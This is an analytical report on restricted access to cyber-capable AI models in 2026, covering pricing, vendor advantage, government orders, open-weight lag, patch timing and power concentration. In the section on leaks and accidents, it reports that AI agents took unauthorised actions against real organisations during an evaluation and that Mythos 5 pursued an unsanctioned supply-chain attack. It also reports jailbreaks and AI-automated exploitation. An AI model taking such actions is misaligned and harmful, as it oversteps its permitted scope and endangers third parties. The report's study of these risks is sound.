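Accredited users mostly pay for their own access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open only to customers who have a paid plan or billing set up. Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, but its users give up some privacy because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

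### What a place in the channel is worth

Security vendors that partner with a developer can use its model on their own software and also sell the results to organisations that the developer did not admit. CrowdStrike and Cisco have been in this position with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that access to models is a source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, because the two companies can choose which defenders get it. It reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

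Mythos 5.2 appears to give vendors a real but limited advantage over those using other frontier models. Help Net Security reports, citing Anthropic, that an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by all the other frontier models the firm had tried. At least one of those models found each of the rest. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. Anthropic's partners know their own results, but a company is unlikely to publicise customers who saw no improvement.

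Vendors can also use accreditation in their advertising. Cycode, which sells tools for securing software, announced that it had joined the Cyber Verification Program and gained "verified access to the full dual-use capabilities of Claude". Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reports similar access for ArmorCode, another security company. Accreditation protects a vendor from competitors less than a Glasswing invitation did, because any competitor that meets the published requirements can apply.

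RUSI's commentary argues that giving the US government early access can act as a "moat" that protects a developer from competitors and can help it win government contracts. That advantage has limits, since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic even though the company had let the government test its models since 2024. Any procurement advantage for the trusted partners chosen under the executive order is hard to measure because nobody has published their names. A partner could mention its status in a bid only if officials and the developer allowed it to.

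### What developers lose

Delaying sales of a model also delays some of the revenue from it. OpenAI lost up to 13 days of wider sales of GPT-5.6, though it could still sell GPT-5.5. Anthropic waited 63 days, though it might not have had the computing capacity to serve Mythos Preview to everyone who wanted it. Neither company has said how much revenue it lost.

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how the Commerce order affected Anthropic's value and its planned public share sale. While the order was in force, its pessimistic 90-day valuation of Anthropic was about $627 billion. After Lutnick lifted the controls, that figure rose towards $720 billion, while the median stayed near $1.1 trillion. The median date for the share sale moved from December to November 2026, and the latest plausible date from April 2028 into 2027. These figures are one forecaster's model estimates rather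 than measured losses, but they suggest that the order mainly made bad outcomes worse and had little effect on the median one. FutureSearch thought that lifting the controls had undone between half and three-quarters of the downside damage, and that the rest would remain because Commerce could act again.

### Smaller developers and the August framework

Smaller developers have a different complaint about the government's review of new models: companies that officials did not invite to the August briefing could not read the resulting framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that only a handful of companies attended. According to other accounts, some smaller companies were there too. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff from Nvidia,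 which publishes its own open models, also took part.

Smaller and open-model developers fear that the framework will lead customers to prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved". Nolan reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. Being exempt could be worse for them than being included, because a cautious bank might choose a reviewed model over an equally safe exempt one.

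The reply is that the burden of review falls on the companies that are already ahead. The framework focuses on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A small company with a less capable model can launch it at any time, while the leaders may have to wait up to 30 days before even their trusted partners get a model. Nolan also reads the framework as limiting how the developer's own staff can use the model during the review. If that is right, it could slow the company's research as well as its sales, because developers use unreleased models in their own work.

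This is a good answer to the fear of direct costs, but the review may still help incumbents by making their products look safer. So far, the White House publishes no list of reviewed models for buyers to consult and says that it does not approve releases, and Nolan gives no example of a customer who switched because of the review. The secrecy is a more immediate problem for a company that expects to reach the frontier soon. Axios expected the framework to set the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk while the government holds a model. The leading companies had a chance to comment on those rules, but a newcomer might first see them when its own launch depended on them.

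### Kimi K3 and the pressure from substitutes

Exclusive access loses value when somebody else offers a similar capability. On 16 July 2026, one week after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within 24 hours it ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to lead the evaluator Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The Next Web adds that it came third on a broader index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model also outranked Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, after which customers would no longer depend on the company for access.

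David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the release "concerning". He blamed bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. He also accused companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government the power to block models that fail independent safety tests.

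Moonshot must have been developing Kimi K3 before the June order, and a 13-day preview is too short to explain much of the company's progress. The model is therefore not evidence that American access controls let China catch up. Sacks had a stronger point about what might happen next. If officials had held back GPT-5.6 for two months, OpenAI would have had to compete against Kimi K3 with its best model off the market.

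Safeguards can also drive customers to a rival. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Sacks cited 15 security bugs that K3 had fixed after Fable and OpenAI's Codex refused to. Alex Stamos, who had organised the open letter against the Commerce order, replied that the administration's own alarm had forced this trade-off. Anthropic had tightened Fable's filter to get the order lifted. This single example shows why a buyer might prefer a slightly weaker model that will do the work, but not how often this happens.

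Some reviewers thought the excitement about K3 was overdone. Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, considered GPT-5.6 Luna better and cheaper than K3. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, expected K3 to usually lose to the top closed models. Skill at front-end coding also does not show that a model can find flaws in an operating system. K3 therefore competed more directly with Fable and GPT-5.6 than with Mythos.

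Many buyers had begun switching to Chinese open-weight models before K3 appeared, mainly to save money. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that these models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. Large companies often buy directly from the companies that make the models, so OpenRouter's ranking may overstate how far the whole market has moved.

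Anthropic did not immediately cut its main prices in response to K3. Fable 5.1 kept the June price in September, although Anthropic reduced some other charges. Anthropic cut the price by 20% with Fable 5.2 in November, and competition may have been one of several reasons.

The US government could also weaken a substitute by restricting it. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and accused Chinese firms of copying American models by distillation. Fortune (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, instead praised an investor's call to let the free market work. Sanctions might keep some American companies from using Chinese models, but would do much less to protect American developers' sales in countries that did not impose them.

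### A security measure or a way of selling?

The developers' channels can reasonably be considered part of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access, offer different versions to different customers, and use credits to attract new ones. Axios' June article on the two companies notes that selective access lets them limit dangerous capabilities to defenders while earning money from those capabilities as they consider going public. RUSI's commentary likewise treats staged release as an established business model.

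Some restrictions directly protect the developer's business. Jacobs reports that Fable's filters also check for distillation attempts and send those requests to Opus 4.8. This may keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but it also makes the product harder for competitors to copy. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called the split between Fable and Mythos "the best product choice for users". She was talking about giving users the most value, so the remark alone is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

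The pricing supports the security explanation better than the idea that Anthropic is profiting from scarcity. A company trying to do that would normally charge more for the restricted version, but Anthropic charges Mythos and Fable users the same. It also turns away some applicants who could pay. Commercial pressure seems to have pushed it towards wider access. Chris Boehm, a technology chief at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that releasing Fable was partly a competitive move, since being first to market mattered, and that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

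The timing of wider access cannot show whether a developer restricted a model more to protect people from attacks or to profit from exclusivity. Once attackers and customers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, withholding the model protects fewer people and exclusivity is worth less to the seller. A developer with either motive would therefore widen access at about the same time.

The government's interventions are harder to describe as product strategy. OpenAI objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 but accepted them, and the Commerce Department stopped the sale of Fable 5 even though the seller and buyers were willing and the price was published.

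## Does restricted access improve security?

Developers and officials defend these channels on the grounds that they keep a dangerous capability from attackers while defenders use it to repair the systems it threatens. For cybersecurity, the argument has five premises:

- The model gives attackers real help.
- Defenders can use it to remove weaknesses.
- Attackers lack an equivalent for long enough.
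- The channel does not leak.
- The chosen users protect the systems that matter.

Even if all five hold, restricted access has to improve security more than the realistic alternative of selling the model publicly with safeguards and relaxing them for verified users. OpenAI took that approach with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the same month Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market.

### How much the models help attackers

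The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both models through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. In the simulation, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts that could use up to 100 million tokens each.

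AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported two successes for GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the same simulation on two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The table combines these results with those in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

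| Model | Availability | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General sale | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Invitation only | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Invitation only | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | General sale | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights from late July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

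Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. Two equally capable models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once given access, but AISI could not say how it would perform against a well-defended one. The first version failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, but the newer version completed it in three out of ten attempts.

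Attackers had already found weaker models useful. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model, with custom software around it, to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The case supports the premise that models help attackers, but it also shows that restricting only the newest model leaves attackers with useful tools.

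### What GPT-5.5 changes

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, any customer could therefore buy a model with results similar to those of Mythos. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to this and to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did equally well when its user gave it more structure.

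However, AISI's results measure what a model can do, which may be more than a customer can get from it. For their July tests, AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which the public versions keep. An attacker who buys access to GPT-5.5 has to get past its refusals and risks a ban. That slows attackers down but may not stop a determined one, since AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested up to late 2025.

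If GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, OpenAI showed that a developer could sell such a model without helping attackers, and Anthropic's invitation list was stricter than necessary. If the safeguards failed, attackers had help comparable to what Anthropic's model could provide by late April, regardless of what Anthropic did. Either way, GPT-5.5 weakens the case for keeping an entire model off the market, but not the case for checking users before removing safeguards, which OpenAI also did.

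Anthropic could reply that its safeguards were not ready in April and that it could not know how soon a competitor would launch. That is a fair defence of the original decision, but a weaker defence of continuing the restriction into the summer. There is no known public count of attacks that used either model, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### What defenders gained

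Mozilla's Firefox is the strongest example of a defensive benefit. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to Mozilla's better methods for steering them, running them at scale and filtering out worthless reports. Those methods would also improve the results of a public model. Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, more than people reported in any single month of 2025. According to Anthropic, Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. The benefit of *restricted* access is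 therefore the difference between what defenders achieved with Mythos and what they would have achieved with the best public model. In Mozilla's case that difference was large, but smaller than one would infer from the headline figures.

The number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published across the industry spiked in July. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that this is partly because vulnerabilities have become easier to find, but adds that more people may also have been looking. Published vulnerabilities also aren't necessarily fixed, as Glasswing's low patching rates show.

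RUSI raises a different objection, that attention to frontier models may distract organisations from basic security such as login controls, resistance to phishing and checks on their suppliers' software. An attacker who steals an administrator's password doesn't need an unknown software flaw. Defenders can work on both, and after testing Mythos Preview, AISI itself recommended installing updates regularly, controlling access and keeping good logs. But these measures take staff time, and a security team that spends the summer sorting through thousands of AI-generated reports has less time for them.

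### How far behind are open-weight models?

Criminals who want to avoid safeguards and monitoring altogether can use open-weight models. The time these models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a reasonable measure of the defenders' head start.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the closed model Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But on simulated networks it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, another closed model, which was nearly seven months older.

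Two other estimates fall within AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a lag of 5.7 months, based on a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of open-weight models |
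|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably overstated their lag slightly. It treats its result from the simulated networks as weaker evidence than its results from the short tasks because it has only a few networks.

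Other evidence suggests that open models are further behind closed ones than usually estimated. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It covers general capability rather than hacking, and testers run open models on outside services, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

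An average lag is also a poor guide to how soon open-weight models will match one unusually capable model. If Epoch measured its lag of six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. By that measure, no open-weight model had caught up with Mythos by mid-October, more than six months after Anthropic announced it.

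The July tests support the same conclusion. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai's own results are less reassuring. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Open models may therefore have nearly caught up at finding flaws while remaining well behind at turning them into attacks. They are also cheaper to run. AISI spent roughly $85 on one attempt to attack its simulated network with Opus 4.6, and estimated that the same attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less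 capable open model.

The size of the advantage depends on how fast frontier models improve. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace continued, closed models with a lead of four to seven months could handle tasks about two to three times as long as open models could.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer believe governments can confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. This is a strong objection to restricting a capability permanently. But Anthropic expected competitors to catch up within 6 to 12 months, and the objection leaves open whether defenders can do enough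 before then.

The open-weight lag is also the wrong measure for some attackers. A government that has its own AI laboratory or can steal a model may catch up sooner, while a criminal group without the skill to set up an open model may take longer.

### What defenders can repair in five months

Suppose the head start lasts five months, or 150 days. The number of vulnerable systems defenders can fix before attackers catch up depends on how long each stage of a repair takes.

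Assume defenders find flaws at a steady pace throughout the 150 days, and that checking and reporting each one takes 30 days. Writing the patch takes another 14 days, the average Anthropic gave for serious flaws in open-source software. Customers then have to install it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Assume this pace continues, so that half of the remaining systems get the patch every 55 days.

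If a flaw is found at the start of the period, the patch is ready after 44 days, and 74% of affected systems install it in the remaining 106 days. If the flaw is found halfway through, only 31 days remain after the patch is ready, and 32% install it. If it is found after day 106, the patch comes too late to protect any system. Averaged over the whole period, defenders close **32%** of the exposure, counting each flaw on each affected system once.

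The general formula is

share closed = [R − (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−R/h))] ÷ H

where H is the head start in days, R is what remains of it after checking and patching a flaw found at the start, and h is the number of days in which half of the systems install a patch. If R is zero or less, the share is zero.

The next table varies repair speed and the length of the head start. All the delays are assumptions except the two published figures above.

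| Type of software | Checking and patching | Time for half of systems to install | 3-month head start | 5-month head start | 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 14 days | 7 days | 73% | 84% | 89% |
| Ordinary business software | 44 days | 55 days | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| A volunteer project built into other products | 90 days | 55 days | 0% | 12% | 28% |

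Faster repairs help more than a longer restriction. Two more months of head start would raise the middle row from 32% to 46%, while repairing business software as quickly as browsers are repaired would raise it to 84%. This favours channels that come with money and staff for patching. A very short delay achieves little. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners had access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the calculation, two weeks is just long enough for a browser maker to finish its first patch, but not for any user to install it. The delay could still help Z.ai improve its own safeguards.

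The calculation optimistically assumes that every flaw gets a patch. Anthropic's totals implied that only about 7% of verified flaws had a patch by early October, six months after Glasswing began, so users could have installed patches for at most that share. Verizon's figure is probably optimistic too, because organisations prioritise flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Closing 32% of the exposure may prevent more or less than 32% of attacks, because partial patching works better against attacks that need several flaws than against those that need only one. If any one of ten flaws lets an attacker in, closing most of them may achieve little. Even at the browser's rate of 84%, the chance that all ten are closed is only about 17%, assuming each repair is independent of the others. But many attacks need several flaws in sequence, and repairing any one of them stops the attack. If an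 attack needs three particular flaws, each with a 32% chance of repair, the chance that at least one is repaired is just over two-thirds on the same assumption.

### When a patch helps the attacker

Attackers can compare the code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. This used to take scarce expertise in reverse engineering. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight complete attacks that turned an ordinary user's access into full control. Anthropic's public models could also do this with their safeguards off, though less often.

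By late October, an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users, so even people who updated promptly would have been exposed.

For a patched flaw, the head start may therefore end when the fix becomes public rather than when attackers get a model as good as Mythos. A hospital that takes two months to install updates could be in more danger after a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw than before, at least until it installs the fix. Software makers can reduce the danger by shipping fixes as soon as they publish them and by withholding details of the flaw. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its bug reports private for several months after a fix, though it released some early because of the interest in its work with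 Mythos. Leaving the flaw unrepaired is not a good alternative, because attackers may find it on their own.

### Leaks and accidents

A group that Anthropic had never vetted was using Mythos Preview from its first day, so the strict assumption that no unvetted user gets access was false for Glasswing. Anthropic could cut off that group's access, but if the weights were stolen, vetted users would lose their head start over everyone who received a copy.

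Each new member of an access programme makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that every organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. A programme with enough members to protect most important software will probably leak at some point, so monitoring members and being able to cut off their access matter at least as much as how they are chosen.

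Choosing users carefully doesn't prevent accidents either. AISI, a government tester that no developer would suspect of criminal intent, disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In October, it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other organisations depend on). Restricting access reduces the number of people running such a model, and so probably the number of accidents, but it can't ensure that trusted users keep the model under control.

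### Do the chosen users protect what matters?

Anthropic chose organisations for Glasswing on a sensible principle. When the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, so giving the model to one such company may protect more people than giving it to 1,000 of its customers.

The principle doesn't help with software that only its user can repair. A regional power company may run programs that its own engineers wrote 15 years ago, or equipment whose maker has gone out of business. No vendor will scan those systems. The company needs access to a capable model, or help from a firm that has access. Until October, it could not apply for Mythos.

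Excluding such organisations is easiest to justify in the first weeks, when a few large vendors have more flaws to fix than they can manage and each new member adds a risk of leaks. It becomes harder to justify as open-weight models improve. Once attackers can use a model like GLM-5.3 without permission, a power company still waiting for approval faces a greater threat without the better model that approval would give it.

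On the whole, the evidence supports a short restriction for software whose makers can find, repair and distribute fixes quickly. It gives much less support for a long one, because most of the remaining repairs need human work rather than a better model. The evidence also favors verifying users over inviting them, because verification admits more defenders while still keeping models without safeguards from anonymous users.

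### Biology has no patch

The argument for a head start doesn't apply to biology, where there is no flaw to patch. Vaccines, treatments and better screening of DNA orders reduce the danger, but they usually take years rather than weeks. The security case for restricting access in biology therefore depends on keeping the capability away from the few people who would misuse it.

A delay therefore achieves less in biology than in cybersecurity. Five months of restricted access can leave computer systems permanently safer. In biology, the same restriction mostly limits how many people have the capability during those months, and the risk returns when the restriction ends or an open-weight model catches up. However, a biological access channel needs fewer members to be useful, because vaccine research takes place in a limited number of laboratories that reviewers can identify, whereas almost every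 organisation has software to defend.

The premise that the model gives attackers real help is also less certain in biology. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models, while the comparison group relied on the internet.

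Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

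The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into capable virologists. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people in either group finished the workflow that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate, and the pooled range includes both a modest reduction in success and more than a doubling.

The trial also tested only novices, and the models it used are now more than a year old. A trained biologist who lacks one particular skill might gain more from the same model. No comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model appears to have been published, so developers are restricting biological answers based on written tests, expert judgement and the scale of the possible harm. That can be reasonable when a single successful attack could kill a great many people, but the evidence is weaker than it is for cybersecurity,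 where testers have watched models carry out attacks.

Limiting biological capabilities to approved users may also be difficult. Some of these capabilities come from specialised models, such as those that predict or design proteins, whose developers may publish a paper but restrict access to the model. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information, which would let users bypass the application process. In a related study of open-weight protein models, AISI found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective and selective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

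## Do these channels concentrate power?

A channel can improve security and still give some people power over others. Critics who say the 2026 channels concentrate power may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Admitted users gain a lasting advantage over those left out | Members get something valuable that others cannot get, and the benefit outlasts the head start |
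| Whoever selects the users gains leverage | Applicants or developers badly want something the selector controls, no binding rule limits the selector's choice, and the selector can use it for other ends |
| Exclusive access could help a small group take or keep power illegitimately | AI can replace many of the people whose cooperation a seizure of power requires, a few people have far better AI than everyone else, and nobody stops them in time |

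### Lasting advantages for those admitted

Glasswing members benefited from months of access to a model that outsiders could not buy, and some found far more flaws with it than with public models. But RUSI's commentary warns against treating early access as inherently better. Developers themselves admit that benchmark scores do not show how useful a model is in real operations. A company without staff who can check and repair flaws may gain little from having a model a month early.

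Defenders of the channels can also point out that head starts are short. Customers OpenAI left out of the GPT-5.6 preview waited 13 days. Security professionals waited 182 days before they could apply for Mythos, a delay long enough to matter commercially but not permanent.

However, a benefit can outlast the head start that produced it. Suppose early access wins a security vendor ten extra customers a month, and the vendor loses 2% of those remaining each month after the head start ends. A six-month head start brings in 60 customers, of whom 37 remain two years after it ends. A 13-day head start brings in about four, of whom two or three remain.

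Short head starts add up when the same partners keep getting them. If a developer releases a new frontier model every four months and always gives it to the same partners one month early, outsiders are a model behind for a quarter of the time. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already used, so an early invitation carried over into the next arrangement. The order on trusted partners doesn't require officials or developers to rotate which partners get access.

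How much outsiders lose also depends on what members do with the model. Outsiders benefit when Mozilla repairs Firefox, but not when a bank repairs software that only it runs. In their 2026 Lawfare article *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that organisations outside the trusted group will be less prepared for new cyber threats. That worry applies mainly to organisations that have to repair their own systems.

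Users would still be unequal under open sale. A company with $10 million to spend on scanning its code can buy a thousand times as much as a hospital with $10,000, and it can hire people to deal with the results. A selector can correct for this by giving credits to organisations that could not otherwise afford the model, as Anthropic did for some open-source projects. But Glasswing's launch partners included several of the richest companies in the world, and they were eligible for credits too. Restricted access therefore gave a further advantage to some companies that would also have done well under open sale.

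The first claim is strongest for security vendors and for organisations that repeatedly get early access. It is weak for a single short preview, especially when excluded users can buy the previous model.

### Leverage for whoever selects

Whoever chooses who gets access to a model can gain influence even if access gives users only a brief advantage, because companies may be willing to do a lot to avoid losing access. A developer has leverage over organisations that want its model, and a government that can delay the model or veto its customers has leverage over the developer.

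Anthropic and OpenAI can both withdraw access at their sole discretion. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. A member might hesitate to criticise the developer in public or to buy from a competitor. There is no publicly known case of either developer using its security programme to punish a critic, but people who fear losing access have a reason not to report one.

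The government's leverage over developers is better documented. Hurel, writing for RUSI, explains it through *securitisation*, a term from security studies for recasting an issue as an existential threat. Once people accept that an issue is so urgent, they also accept exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers, with less debate and disclosure than they would normally expect. The signs Hurel lists include calling AI models "capabilities" and renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. She accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but objects that a few people now decide who may use it, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

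One consequence she expects is *capture*, in which governments shape what AI companies sell. This is the opposite of the regulatory capture that David Sacks complained about, in which companies shape the rules. Developers have no shared standard for access, so each one negotiates with the government alone, and officials can press hardest on the company with the least room to refuse, such as one they have just labelled a supply-chain risk. If a shared standard existed, a developer could point to it to resist a demand, and its competitors would face the same demand.

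Hurel also notes that Trump and other officials have favoured government stakes in AI companies, after the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. If the government owned part of one developer and also helped choose every developer's first customers, it would have a financial interest in those choices.

The events of June support much of this account. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 that it openly disliked, two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. Anthropic had earlier sued the administration for retaliation over the Pentagon dispute. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) points out that the company did not accuse the administration outright of retaliating this time. Anthropic may have had no evidence of retaliation, or it may have cared more about getting its models back than about starting another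 dispute.

Frazier and Rozenshtein show how informal the government's decisions could be. On 21 May, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony for President Trump's AI order about three hours before it was due to begin. Sacks had called Trump that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing regime. Trump signed the order 12 days later. In June, another call may have had the opposite effect. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, describes the Fable shutdown as apparently triggered by concern about a jailbreak and a call from Amazon's Andy Jassy. When no fixed procedure governs a decision, people who can reach the president or a cabinet secretary also gain influence.

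Frazier and Rozenshtein also say that letting officials help select trusted partners "hands officials a lever to pick winners and losers", especially when the benchmark behind the scheme is classified. They were writing about a leaked draft, but their point still applies to the signed order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts nearly identical, although the signed one shortens the government's preview.

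Yet they thought the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, because the cyber threat was serious and, without an order, the government would still get access through back channels, on terms it set case by case. Later events only partly supported this view. Within three weeks of their article, with the order already signed, Commerce sent Anthropic a private letter unrelated to the order's procedure, so the voluntary scheme had not replaced the back channels.

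The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objects on different grounds. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs quotes FIRE's legislative counsel, John Coleman, who called the government's intervention a "power grab" and warned of a few people controlling "an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability. FIRE holds that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce. It argues that if courts decide otherwise, nothing would stop officials from dictating a model's output.

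This objection is strong against an order like the one on Fable, which stopped the public from using a model to write essays as well as to search code. It is weaker against a channel that restricts only help with hacking, since everyone can still use the public model to write whatever they like. The First Amendment also restrains the government, not private companies, so an applicant whom OpenAI turns away could not rely on it.

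#### Who should select instead?

If the government stayed out, unelected developers would choose who gets access. In May more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked the White House to require a review of the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that they feared "unelected elites" could have undue control over AI. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar concern about Glasswing. It describes Anthropic's behavior as responsible but objects that a private company decided, by its own criteria, which infrastructure was important enough to protect.

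This is a good reply to anyone who wants only to remove the government's role. An organisation refused by one developer can at least try another, which limits each developer's leverage, but there is only one federal government to apply to.

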